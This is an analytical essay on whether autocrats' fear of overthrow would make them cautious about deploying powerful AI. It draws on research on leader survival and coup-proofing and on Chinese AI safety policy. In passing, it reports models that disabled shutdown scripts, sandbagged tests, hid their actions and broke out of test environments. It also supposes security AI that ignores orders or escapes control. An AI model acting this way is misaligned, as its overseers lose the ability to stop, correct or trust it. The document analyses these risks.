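By the end of 1916 Germany's political leaders badly wanted a peace they could present at home as good enough, and Britain would not offer one. The Germans turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Goemans and Fey treat this as a deliberate gamble. The United States joined in April 1917, Germany lost in 1918, and the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands. In Russia, the tsar lost his throne in 1917, and the Bolsheviks shot him and his family the following year.

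The German case has other explanations. The navy's leaders thought submarines could force Britain to give up before American troops arrived in large numbers, so the plan may have looked less desperate to them than it does in hindsight. How much civilian leaders decided is also debatable. In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016), the political scientist Alexander Downes describes pre-war Germany as a state whose civilian officials had no input into military strategy.

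Even if Goemans is right about both countries, the most absolute rulers did not have the most reason to gamble. A dictator who could expect to survive a moderate defeat would have had good reason to accept one.

### How conflict affects the risk of removal

To find out how conflict affects leaders more generally, Goemans followed 2,130 leaders in 164 countries from 1919 to 2003. He used a competing-risks model to estimate separately how much a war or a crisis changes a leader's risk of regular and irregular removal. He adjusted for regime type, national wealth and growth, civil war, the leader's age and several other characteristics.

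Defeat in war multiplied the risk of irregular removal by about eight (a coefficient of 2.096) but had no significant effect on regular removal. One sentence in the article describes defeat as reducing the risk, but the table of results and the rest of the discussion show that this is a mistake. Defeat in a lesser international crisis multiplied the risk of irregular removal by about 2.4. Starting a conflict cut that risk by roughly 65%, apart from any effect of winning or losing.

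A war can protect a ruler by sending the people who might overthrow him to the front. In 1978 Idi Amin was purging his inner circle in Uganda, and soldiers loyal to his vice-president revolted. Survivors fled to Tanzania, and Amin sent troops after them, which started a war. When Tanzanian forces recaptured the territory Amin's troops had taken, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers and concluded that Amin's men had executed them as mutineers and left them to look like battle casualties. But the Tanzanians and Ugandan rebels drove Amin from power in 1979.

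Goemans's estimates make it possible to compare an autocrat's options. These are the risks of irregular removal for one who came to power irregularly himself:

| What he does in his first year | Removed within one year | Removed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at peace | 9% | 21% |
| Starts a crisis and wins | 1% | 12% |
| Starts a crisis and loses | 8% | 24% |
| Starts a war and wins | 1% | 10% |
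| Starts a war and loses | 24% | 43% |

Taken at face value, these figures imply that starting a war would lower his five-year risk if his chance of defeat were less than about one in three. This threshold is only illustrative, because the estimated benefit of winning a war is very uncertain. A crisis short of war looks like a much better gamble, since losing one adds only about three percentage points to that risk.

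But losing a war doubles his risk. Goemans points out in a footnote that this contradicts Downs and Rocke's mechanism, in which even defeat leaves the leader no worse off. An autocrat who fears a coup usually still has a lot to lose. He may have reason to start a conflict anyway, but mainly because the conflict could protect him.

The estimates can't show how much of the danger the war itself caused. A ruler who starts a war because his officers are already plotting might have fallen anyway, and Goemans did not have room to model how leaders choose their wars. He does consider whether leaders avoided any war that might destroy them. If they had, defeat and irregular removal would be only weakly related in the data. The relationship is strong, so at least some leaders either misjudged the risk or accepted it.

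Starting a conflict reduced the risk of irregular removal for autocrats and leaders of mixed regimes, but not for democratic leaders. A president who can expect to leave through an election has little to gain from a war and could lose her safe retirement if it goes badly. In this comparison, leaders with better prospects have more reason to be careful, whereas the argument about AI assumes that leaders with worse prospects do.

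Debs and Goemans also estimated that defeat multiplied an autocrat's risk of losing office by about 2.3 (a coefficient of 0.843). They found no significant effect on a democratic leader's risk. They argue that leaders make concessions more readily when the outcome of a dispute matters less to their hold on office and when losing office is less terrible. A dictator who gives up a border province might look weak to his generals, so he may demand better terms than his opponent will grant. The two countries may then fight even though a compromise would have been better for both.

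In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans also treat forcible removal as the main danger. They argue that starting a war can be rational for a leader who faces a high risk of forcible removal in peacetime, even if defeat would probably bring punishment. Because that risk changes from month to month, it could also explain why the same regime goes to war in one year and not in another.

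One of their cases is General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina's military junta when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. The navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, had supported Galtieri's rise on condition that he act on the islands, so breaking the promise could have led to another coup. Goemans also notes that about 38% of the South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982 lost it irregularly, and about three-quarters of those were punished. Galtieri went to prison after losing the war.

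Other scholars interpret the same war differently. Jessica Weeks, who studies how dictatorships make decisions about war, doubts that Galtieri was afraid of punishment, because few of his immediate predecessors had suffered any. Alex Weisiger, another contributor to the roundtable, thinks the junta had more ordinary reasons for optimism. Britain had privately been willing to hand over the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and to retake them it would have to land troops thousands of miles from home. The junta also accepted a diplomatic process with Chile over the Beagle Channel that ended in an unfavourable settlement, so it did not gamble at every opportunity.

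Studies have found little support for the broader theory that leaders start conflicts to escape trouble at home. In 1987 Patrick James complained that seldom had "so much common sense in theory found so little support in practice". According to Goemans's review of later work, American presidents' popularity had no significant connection with their use of force, but British governments behaved more aggressively when support for the prime minister's party was low. Foreign governments may avoid quarrels with leaders who seem eager for a war, which would make the motive hard to detect. Goemans argues that the evidence is weak because earlier researchers grouped together leaders who feared an election and leaders who feared a coup.

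### Autocrats who answer to their colleagues

In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Weeks reports that civilian autocracies where a powerful elite can hold the leader to account are no more belligerent overall than democracies. Personalist rulers have nobody who can reliably restrain or remove them, and the way they come to power tends to favor people who are already readier to use force.

Her later book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), which the roundtable reviews, divides autocracies into four types. In a "machine", the leader answers to civilian colleagues, and in a "junta", to military officers. "Bosses", who have civilian backgrounds, and "strongmen", who have military ones, answer to nobody. Bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than machines or democracies to start militarised disputes, which include threats as well as uses of force. They were also more likely to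 lose their wars, but more likely to stay in power after losing. Saddam Hussein, whom Weeks classes as a boss, invaded Kuwait in 1990, suffered a crushing defeat and ruled Iraq for another twelve years.

Personalist leaders are punished after losing power far more often than party leaders, yet Weeks finds them more reckless. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a worse fate makes a ruler more careful. The reason is probably that the danger of a failure depends both on whether it would remove the ruler from power and on what would happen to him afterward. A strongman who would face a terrible fate may still risk losing a war if he thinks his guards will keep him in power. A party leader may be more careful, even though his fate would be milder, because his colleagues could vote him out within a week.

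Her findings therefore support a narrower form of the third premise, that leaders are more careful about failures that are likely to remove them from office. They don't support the prediction that the rulers who fare worst after leaving office will be the most careful.

In his review, Goemans objects that a group able to punish a leader can also push him into a war he would otherwise have avoided, as he thinks Anaya did with Galtieri. Downes makes a similar point about civilian governments that don't control their armies. In pre-war Japan, the armed forces could bring down a government by withdrawing their minister from the cabinet, and in 1931 the army provoked a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders. A leader in such a state may be in more danger if he refuses a risky policy than if he adopts it. The same could happen with AI if generals wanted a system that the ruler distrusted.

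Weisiger points out that the four types leave out many autocracies. By his figures, they cover 2,053 country-years (one country in one year) between 1945 and 2000, about 41% of the total. New or unstable regimes account for another 1,475, and other stable autocracies, many of them monarchies, for 1,446. Communist states also make up more than 60% of the country-years in machines, and they might have been cautious for ideological reasons, perhaps because they believed history was on their side. Weisiger's preliminary check suggests that ideology doesn't explain the result, since non-communist machines such as Mexico seem to account for most of it.

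### Rulers who weaken their own armies

How dictators treat their armed forces may be a better guide to how they would treat AI than how they decide whether to go to war. An army, like a powerful AI system, is useful to a ruler but might turn against him. Many rulers accept a much weaker army to reduce that danger.

Downes summarises the methods rulers use to prevent coups, which scholars call coup-proofing. Rulers replace competent officers with loyal but incompetent ones, set up several independent armed forces, stop neighbouring units from communicating, and allow little realistic training. These measures make a coup harder to organise but also weaken the army in battle. A ruler who adopts them knowing this is giving up some of his country's power to keep control of the rest.

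A ruler with these priorities might well reject a highly capable military AI that he couldn't control in favour of a less capable one that he could. This is the best evidence from autocrats' past behaviour that they would be careful with AI they couldn't control. It doesn't show that they are cautious in general, and Amin, for example, purged his army and then started a war with a neighbour.

The same distrust could also lead a ruler to adopt AI if drones that obeyed only him could replace the officers he fears.

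### Clinging to office

Fear of punishment also makes leaders hold on to power for longer, which sometimes does their countries great harm. Prorok, in a dissertation at the University of Maryland, studied government and rebel leaders in a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010. Leaders who were responsible for their side's part in the war were less likely to end it or make concessions, and their wars were more likely to end in extreme outcomes, such as total defeat. These leaders were also more likely to be punished if the war went badly, which gave them a reason to fight on.

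The people with the most to fear from losing power were the least willing to concede, as Krcmaric also found of leaders with a record of atrocities.

A ruler can cling to power without taking wild risks, for example by cancelling elections, arresting his rivals or refusing to retire. But a ruler who can't safely leave office has more to gain from an AI system that helps him stay.

Leaders sometimes find a safer way out of a failing policy. Quiroz Flores, Bäck and colleagues (2017) found that wars ending in defeat were shorter when leaders replaced their foreign ministers. A new minister can concede defeat and the old one can take the blame, so the leader may not need to keep fighting to avoid punishment. The researchers did not test whether replacing ministers protected the leaders. A leader who has already decided to make peace might also appoint a new minister to negotiate it, so the appointment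 may result from the decision to end the war rather than cause it.

### When a ruler would gamble on AI

The logic of gambling for resurrection would apply to AI only if a ruler expected to lose power soon, believed that the AI could prevent it, and regarded losing control of the AI as no worse for him than being overthrown. A dictator whose garrison commanders have stopped taking his calls might meet all three conditions. If he has an AI security system that could find the plotters within hours, a warning that it may not be fully controllable will probably not stop him from using it.

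Under the formula for the risk threshold, the risk a leader would accept from the AI depends heavily on how likely he is to be overthrown. Suppose he has a 90% chance of being violently overthrown this year and the AI would halve it. With the same values for office, retirement and death as before, he would accept up to about a 66% chance that the AI escaped control and killed him. If his chance of overthrow were only 2% and the AI would lower it to 1%, he would accept a risk of less than 1%.

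A secure ruler meets none of the three conditions. He doesn't expect to lose power, so he has little need for AI to help him keep it. He would compare an AI disaster with another twenty years in power, rather than with execution. He is like the leader in Goemans and Fey's model who already has the support he needs, and for whom any large gamble is a mistake.

Most autocrats are fairly secure in any given year. Even military rulers, who are among the least secure, usually stay in power from one year to the next. But many autocrats face a crisis at some point. A dictator might refuse to use a dangerous AI system for ten years but keep it ready, then switch it on the night the army mutinies. His earlier caution would have been sincere, but neighbouring countries could have inferred very little from it about what he would do in a mutiny.

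But the AI would have to be ready in time. Amin could send soldiers across a border within days, but a ruler who hears rumours of a coup next month can't develop a national surveillance system before then. Starting to build one could also make a coup more likely, because officers who expect machines to replace them have a reason to strike first. War, by contrast, sends restless officers away from the capital. A ruler would do best to install such a system when nobody is threatening him, but that is when he has least reason to accept a large risk.

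The third condition is less likely to hold for a ruler who cares about his children or his party, because they might survive a coup but not an AI that killed everyone.

### Differences between starting a war and deploying AI

Leaders have started wars for thousands of years, so they have some idea of how often wars end badly. Goemans and Fey make the stronger assumption that both sides know the odds. Rulers have no comparable record of how often governments have lost control of a powerful AI system and what happened to their leaders. A ruler would have to rely on engineers and officials who disagree, so he might refuse a safe system or accept a deadly one without meaning to gamble.

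A war also needs an enemy who is willing to fight. Foreign governments may prevent a desperate leader from gambling on war by not provoking him, and sometimes they can offer him terms that make the gamble unnecessary. A ruler can deploy an AI system at home without cooperation from abroad. Foreign governments could still offer him safe exile, which would give him less reason to gamble for survival.

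AI can often be introduced in small steps, which is rarely possible with an invasion. A ruler could try a system in one province, keep it off the military network, and expand its use only if it behaved well. This would reduce the risk without giving up the benefits, so an endangered ruler need not be as reckless as the comparison with war implies. The trial would be less reassuring if the system behaved well only while it had little power.

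The comparison with war may be closest after an AI system has gone wrong. Suppose the dictator personally approved a security AI and learns a year later that it has begun ignoring some of its orders. If he shuts it down, his rivals will find out that his project has failed, and he will lose the protection it gave him. If he says nothing while his engineers look for a repair, he might avoid both. Leaders who were losing wars have faced a similar choice, and those who expected punishment for admitting defeat had reason to fight on. Even rulers who were cautious about deploying an AI system might therefore be slow to shut it down. The president might also hide the problem until after the election, but she risks much less by admitting it.

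An autocrat might find it easier to shut down an AI system if he could blame someone else for its failure, as leaders may do when they replace a foreign minister in a losing war. Dismissing the head of the AI programme would give him a public explanation, but he would have to act while his engineers could still turn the system off.

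## Whether a ruler would see the danger

A ruler can shut down a failing AI system in time only if somebody tells him it is failing. He also needs to know the risk before he deploys it, because a penalty deters people only if they believe they might suffer it. Dictators often have trouble getting honest advice, and there is reason to think that those with the most to fear from losing power get the worst advice.

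### How a rational dictator ends up badly informed

In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) model why a fully rational dictator might not appoint the ablest advisers, even though they could give good advice.

In each round of the model, the dictator is vulnerable to an opponent with probability q, but he can't tell whether he is. He can take a safe course, which carries a penalty, or a risky one without that penalty. He loses power only if he is vulnerable and takes the risky course. He appoints an adviser to judge whether he is vulnerable. The adviser's competence, θ, is the probability of judging this correctly, and it ranges from ½, which is no better than tossing a coin, to 1.

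An adviser who sees signs of danger can report them, in which case the dictator plays safe, survives and pays him a wage, w. Or he can say that all is well. If the dictator survives anyway, he punishes the adviser for lying, which costs the adviser π. If the dictator falls, the opponent rewards the adviser. The adviser lies only if this reward is greater than

w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ) / qθ](w + π)

Suppose the dictator is vulnerable 20% of the time, the adviser's wage is worth 1 and the punishment is a loss of 4. When an adviser who is right 60% of the time sees danger, it is real in only 27% of cases, so he would need a reward of more than 14 to risk lying. For an adviser who is right 90% of the time, the figure is 69%, and a reward of just over 3 is enough. The more accurate adviser is easier to bribe because he knows better when betrayal will succeed.

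The dictator therefore has to choose between competence and loyalty in his advisers, and the more he would lose by falling, the more he favours loyalty. Killing a defeated opponent makes a challenge in the next round less likely, but it also means that whoever eventually defeats him will probably kill him too, for fear of what he would do if he returned. With his life at stake, he appoints less competent advisers. Under some conditions, the model also allows a milder pattern in which winners spare losers and rulers can risk appointing more competent advisers.

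The harsh fates that autocrats can face after losing office are supposed to make them careful about AI, but may also leave them surrounded by people who can't recognise a dangerous system.

Egorov and Sonin apply the model to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Over about 25 years, Vladimir Putin came to rely on old personal connections more than on professional officials, and he gave high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported it. The war badly damaged his regime, and almost a million Russians left the country in the first two years of fighting.

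The evidence about Putin's decision is largely anecdotal, as Egorov and Sonin acknowledge, and it fits their formal model only loosely. They write that a dictator with more at stake is more likely to make a fatal mistake, but in their equations he chooses mediocre advisers because they make him less likely to fall in any one struggle. The drawback is false alarms, which lead him to take wasteful precautions. To explain disasters such as the invasion, Egorov and Sonin add that the same advisers also counsel him on matters that involve no plot against him. That is plausible, but it does not follow from the model.

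### Who would tell him about the AI

The chief engineer of a dictator's security AI would resemble the most competent adviser in the model. He would know which faults could blind the system and when, and plotters would pay well for that knowledge. The dictator would therefore have reason to appoint someone more loyal but less able, who might not notice that the system had begun to ignore some of its orders.

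The problem is smaller if the AI might destroy the government without putting anyone else in charge. No successor would be left to reward the engineer for lying, so in the model the engineer would have no reason to hide the danger. A dictator could safely consult the best experts about that kind of failure, as long as they didn't also learn how to disable his guards.

Engineers may also keep quiet without wishing to betray anyone. An engineer who reports that the ruler's favourite project is unreliable may lose his job immediately. One who says nothing suffers only if the system fails, investigators trace the fault to him and he is still in the same post. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), an article on the limits of state power over AI, points out that a state can't jail AI agents or appeal to their loyalty, and predicts that people will take the blame for what the agents do. The prospect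 of blame might persuade an engineer to record his doubts early, but only if the ruler protects people who do so.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* notes that sellers of surveillance technology have their own reasons to overstate its reliability. The ruler also cannot learn much from watching the system follow orders. A disloyal general may show warning signs, such as avoiding his colleagues or moving his family abroad, but an AI system that has carried out ten thousand orders may look the same whether it is reliable or has a fault that only a coup would trigger.

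If the ruler asked an AI adviser for a second opinion, it might agree with him. CyberPeace, summarising 2026 research by Chandra and colleagues, describes a cycle in which a chatbot endorses a user's half-formed belief, the user returns more confident, and the chatbot endorses it again. These users were private individuals. A ruler could order an AI adviser that argued with him, though a ruler who dismisses ministers for contradicting him may not want one.

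### Whether rulers overrate their control

Rulers may be especially likely to overestimate how well they could control AI because they have so much practice controlling capable people. A dictator who has ruled for twenty years has outlasted every general who plotted against him, and he may credit his skill even if he was partly lucky. He may also expect software to be easier to manage than generals because he thinks engineers can program it to obey. This is conjecture, and the evidence for it is indirect.

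Some of that evidence comes from rulers who lost control of their own regimes. *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examines 316 episodes of democratisation between 1800 and 2015. Mistakes by those in power probably or very probably contributed to between 67% and 85% of them, depending on the definition of democracy. A mistake here means choosing a course when a better one was available, given the real odds. In half of the cases, the old regime made at least two mistakes.

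Many of these mistakes involved overconfidence. Between 19% and 27% of the transitions followed an election or referendum that the regime mishandled, often because the ruler overestimated his popularity. As voting ended in Nicaragua in 1990, President Daniel Ortega was calmly writing his acceptance speech because opinion polls had shown him far ahead, but he lost. In the 2017 working-paper version of *Democracy by mistake*, Treisman also names the illusion of control, which is people's tendency to believe they control events that they don't.

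The closest parallel to an AI that only seems obedient is a trusted insider who turns out to be a reformer. In 7% to 12% of the cases, a regime handed power to someone it expected to preserve the system, and he undermined it. Francisco Franco chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor in Spain and boasted that everything was "tied up, and well tied", but as king, Juan Carlos helped to dismantle the dictatorship. Some of these insiders had hidden their views. Others changed their minds after taking office, so even a perfect test of their loyalty beforehand would have missed them. Tests before deployment could likewise miss an AI system that hides its aims or one whose aims change later.

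These figures can't show how often autocrats are overconfident. Treisman studied only regimes that went on to democratise, so he left out equally overconfident rulers whose regimes did not. He also judged each mistake himself, from historians' accounts written after the outcome was known. And the study doesn't compare autocrats with elected leaders, who may be just as overconfident.

Treisman suggests that rulers may make mistakes most often early and late in their tenure, because newcomers lack experience while veterans grow overconfident and hear only filtered information. If so, the longest-serving dictators could be among the worst judges of whether they can control AI, despite their experience controlling people.

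### Suspicion of people and trust in machines

Autocrats are also unusually alert to betrayal. Some set rival security agencies to watch one another, although *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) stresses that this carries a significant risk of retaliation by the army. One might expect a ruler who takes that risk to guard against disloyal officers to inspect a powerful AI system very closely.

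Rivalry can also improve the ruler's information. Egorov and Sonin extend their model to two advisers, each of whom profits from lying only if the other lies too. Neither can count on the other, so both are harder to bribe, and the dictator can risk appointing more competent people. Two teams of engineers who inspected the same AI separately would give him similar protection. Rival agencies would also have a motive to bring him bad news. The head of military intelligence would gladly report that the interior ministry's new AI was disobeying orders, and might exaggerate, especially if the AI was about to replace his own staff.

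Jack Paine's *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022) gives another reason for suspicion. Paine argues that dictators worry less about a competent army staging a coup than about it failing to save them, since such armies often survive a change of regime intact. An AI system could also serve the next government as well as it served the last one, so a dictator who thinks about his army this way may ask who would inherit his AI. But in Paine's account, a competent army stays loyal when a radical movement threatens everyone in the regime. By the same logic, generals who believed that an AI might displace them all would have good reason to warn the dictator.

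A ruler who distrusts people could equally turn to machines. Roff (2016), in *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression*, argues that authoritarian leaders have strong incentives to buy weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, for use at home. Unlike such weapons, human enforcers are corruptible, jealous and fickle, and have to be paid continually. Feldstein, in *Artificial intelligence and digital repression*, lists help with disloyal subordinates as one of AI's main advantages for autocrats.

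These arguments concern what would benefit a ruler, and no ruler has confirmed that he thinks this way. Machines also could not replace all of his enforcers for some time. A reader who replied to Roff suggested that riot-control robots might need human operators at first, but a few armed loyalists could supervise those operators in a handful of buildings. A ruler could find this arrangement attractive long before he trusted a machine to act alone.

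A ruler with an automated army would still have people to suspect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that insiders, hackers or foreign enemies could take over such an army. A suspicious ruler would probably look for signs of tampering, and he would be right to. But he might also look for a traitor if the system disobeyed him without human help. He could shut it down in the mistaken belief that foreign agents had corrupted it, which would still avoid the danger. Or he could arrest the chief engineer, consider the problem solved and leave the system running.

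Suspicion therefore seems most likely to protect a ruler from AI that secretly serves a rival. It protects him less from AI that nobody controls, or from the slow capture Harari describes, in which the AI becomes the source he trusts most.

### Which failures a ruler would notice

Even when engineers are honest, some AI failures are much easier to see than others. Anastasopoulos and Lian's *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a "calibration dilemma" in systems that search for threats to a regime. Officials must decide how suspicious a person has to look before the system flags them. A lower threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people.

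Because real opponents are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct accusations. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are plotting against the ruler. It would probably catch all ten, but it would also accuse about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one accusation in a thousand would be correct.

Innocent people whom the system flags complain, and their families and employers may too, but the plotters it misses do not. In 2022, officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned bank customers' pandemic health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over frozen deposits. This became a public scandal because the customers knew at once that something was wrong. A ruler who heard about such cases might raise the threshold for flagging someone, and the complaints would stop. The system would then appear to work better while missing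 more of the people he feared.

A ruler would notice an AI system that arrested loyal officials, cut off the electricity or sent police to the wrong district, but would be much less likely to notice one that left a name off a list, softened a report or stopped carrying out a minor order. Local officials could hide even the obvious failures. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that officials suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability and inflate them when they demand vigilance, so leaders wrongly believe that the measurements tell them what is happening.

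An AI system's good record in quiet times may also mislead a ruler. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes an experiment in which Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. The model did worse where earlier censorship had been heavier, because people who censor themselves leave few examples of dissent for it to learn from. Adding more data of the same kind hardly helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which was uncensored, improved its accuracy significantly. Users also keep inventing puns and euphemisms to avoid detection (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

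According to Yang's abstract, quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, accuracy fell most during crises, when people said what they really thought. A ruler could therefore use such a system for years without a serious problem and discover its weakness only during an uprising. This would be a failure of accuracy rather than an escape from control, but either could stay hidden until he most needed the system.

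The calibration dilemma would also apply to software that watched other AI systems for disobedience. If it flagged every oddity, engineers would soon stop reading the alarms, and if it reported only obvious cases, it could miss the early signs. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can't remove this trade-off. That is true as long as the system makes errors, but better AI could make the trade-off much less severe. If only one innocent person in 100,000 set off an alarm, the scan of a million people would produce about ten false accusations instead of 10,000.

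Visible mistakes by an AI might make a ruler more careful. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite research showing that people who see an algorithm make mistakes can become less willing to rely on it. They are writing about citizens, but a dictator might react the same way if his AI wrongly accused a relative. He would then know that the system is unreliable, but not necessarily that it might escape his control.

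### How a democratic leader would find out

A democratic president has more ways than an autocrat to learn that an AI system is failing, and she can't block most of them. Journalists, opposition politicians, courts and auditors all gain by exposing problems that her own officials would rather hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the messiness of democracy is informative, because protests and public quarrels reveal mistakes while there is still time to correct them. An engineer she fired for raising the alarm could tell a newspaper, and would be unlikely to go to prison unless he revealed state secrets.

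These channels are slow and incomplete. The Australian government took about three months to learn that an AI agent had breached its Medicare portal. Much military AI is also kept secret from reporters and most legislators, so a president may know little more than a dictator about the most dangerous systems. Open debate doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Egorov and Sonin cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the United States, a working democracy, began after greatly underestimating the cost of what would follow.

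A moderate difference in the quality of advice could still outweigh the difference in what the two leaders have to lose. In the worked example of risk thresholds, the dictator would accept up to a 3.8% chance of an AI failure that removed him from power, and the president would accept up to 6.3%. If the dictator's advisers understated the risk by about 40% and the president's reported it accurately, the two would accept the same systems. If his advisers understated it by half, he would deploy an AI with a true risk of 7%, and she would refuse it.

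## How autocratic governments have acted so far

A ruler who sees the danger in an AI system still has to get his state to act on it. By late 2026, Chinese officials had written a good deal about losing control of AI, and Xi Jinping had spoken about it in public. Outsiders know much less about whether anyone in China has given up a useful system because of that risk, and the published texts contain little about Xi's own safety.

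### What a personal motive would look like

Any government has ordinary reasons to be careful with AI, such as protecting its citizens and its economy. An autocrat's conduct is therefore evidence of a personal motive only if these reasons can't explain it.

Such evidence might come from comparing how different kinds of autocrats decide whether to buy the same security AI. If fear for themselves drove their decisions, strongmen who rule alone should ask for more proof that the system was controllable than party leaders would, because party leaders usually fare better after losing power. But a strongman also gains more from an AI that keeps him in power, so he might accept more risk than a party leader, as in the worked example of risk thresholds.

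We would also expect a frightened ruler to be more careful with AI in his army, police and intelligence services than in civilian uses such as hospital booking, because a fault in the system that coordinates his guards might bring him down. But most governments are stricter about weapons than about civilian systems, so the difference would be evidence of this fear only if it were larger in autocracies than in democracies. Even if the ruler were afraid, the difference might not appear, because security AI could also save him from a coup.

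The strongest evidence would be a ruler whose caution changed with his hold on power. If a dictator refused a doubtful surveillance system for years and then approved it in the month after a mutiny, concern for his own survival would be the most likely explanation, since the national interest would not have changed so fast. Because this compares the same ruler at different times, differences between countries can't explain the change. But the comparison requires dated decisions about particular systems, which governments rarely publish, and a foreign threat in the same month could explain the approval just as well.

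Outsiders have no such records. They have speeches, guidance documents and some rules, nearly all of them Chinese.

### Xi's statements on AI risk

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's committee of about two dozen senior leaders, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi told the members that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, according to China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). The summary accompanying CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) emphasises that he also wanted China to achieve superiority in AI and improve its own chips and software.

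One specialist in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* observes that China's government chose to spread AI through the economy rather than concentrate resources on a few companies pursuing AGI. That choice may delay the most dangerous systems, but economic policy is enough to explain it.

Xi went further in July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said governments should ensure that AI is "always under human control" and keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. In January he had raised the danger while discussing future technologies in general.

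Arcesati doubts that the speech makes clear what China's leaders fear. They may worry about AI that pursues aims its makers never intended, or they may simply want reliable products. She thinks an essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal suggests a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgement and power.

In the same speech, Xi encouraged open-source AI, promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars, and likened AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. Open release is hard to combine with strict control, because a developer can't recall a model that others have already downloaded. But a Chinese model running on a server in Brazil threatens Xi personally much less than one inside his own security services, and he did not explain how he would control the one inside his services.

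### The AI Safety Governance Framework

China's most detailed official discussion of losing control of AI is in a guidance document that TC260, a national standards committee, has issued every September since 2024 under the direction of the internet regulator. The 2024 version included a scenario in which a future AI acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for control. The Straits Times reported that the 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle.

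TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) moves from scenarios to behaviour that developers have already reported. It describes models that kept working after a user told them to stop, in some cases by altering or disabling the script meant to shut them down. Other models deliberately did worse on tests, hid what they had done, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems to improve their scores. According to the preface, AI has also begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and people might become unable to foresee and control the speed and direction of that improvement.

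A ruler would need to know about these kinds of failure before putting AI in charge of his guards. At least some people in the Chinese state understand them well, though they may not have told Xi. The framework also puts promoting AI innovation first among its aims, so it is not a plan to slow AI development.

It isn't law either. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 version a useful guide to what Chinese experts think, and possibly a preview of technical standards and regulations. In a Chinese television interview about the new version, republished by 华侨网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng said that companies don't have to follow it, but that regulators can measure them against it.

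Not everyone close to the government treats the danger as urgent. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that follows and promotes AI safety work in China.)

### Binding rules

China regulates AI heavily in some areas, but its strictest rules mostly concern dangers other than losing control of AI. In 2026 it finished a regulation on AI companions, chatbots that offer users emotional attachment. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that the regulation bans virtual partners for minors and requires parental consent for children under 14. Under the provisions the University of Cologne describes, a provider must undergo a security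 assessment when it launches a service, makes a major technical change, or passes a million registered users. A chatbot that passes a million users would therefore need an assessment even if it posed no risk of escaping human control.

China has moved slowly on general AI law. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* noted that the regulator had not rushed to issue new binding laws after its rules on generative AI. China has since added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, and three groups of legal scholars have drafted a full AI law for the government to consider.

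The joint guidelines on AI agents that the regulator and other bodies issued in May 2026 come closest to a rule about control. Under them, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, although its standards allow developers to hire outside assessors.

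It is doubtful how much of this caution reaches the laboratories. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, far more than a ruler could follow himself. In its *AI Safety in China* briefs, Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that the Chinese and foreign models it monitored were becoming harder to misuse but no safer against loss of control, and in August that its risk measures had risen severalfold. If Xi is worried, his worry had not produced a visible improvement by August.

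Military and police systems would be more informative than chatbots, but there is little public information about them. In 2018 Xi encouraged the use of AI in governance and public security, the South China Morning Post reported. In September 2026 China's deputy representative to the United Nations urged governments to be careful with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Neither statement shows whether Chinese generals need stronger proof that they can control AI than Chinese hospitals do. The second was also about war between countries, not the danger a ruler might face from his own AI systems.

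### What "controllable" means

Chinese officials use the word "controllable" in several senses. The only one relevant to the argument about rulers is that people should be able to interrupt an AI system. TC260 means this when it writes about models that disable their shutdown scripts, and the guidelines on agents also use "control" in this sense.

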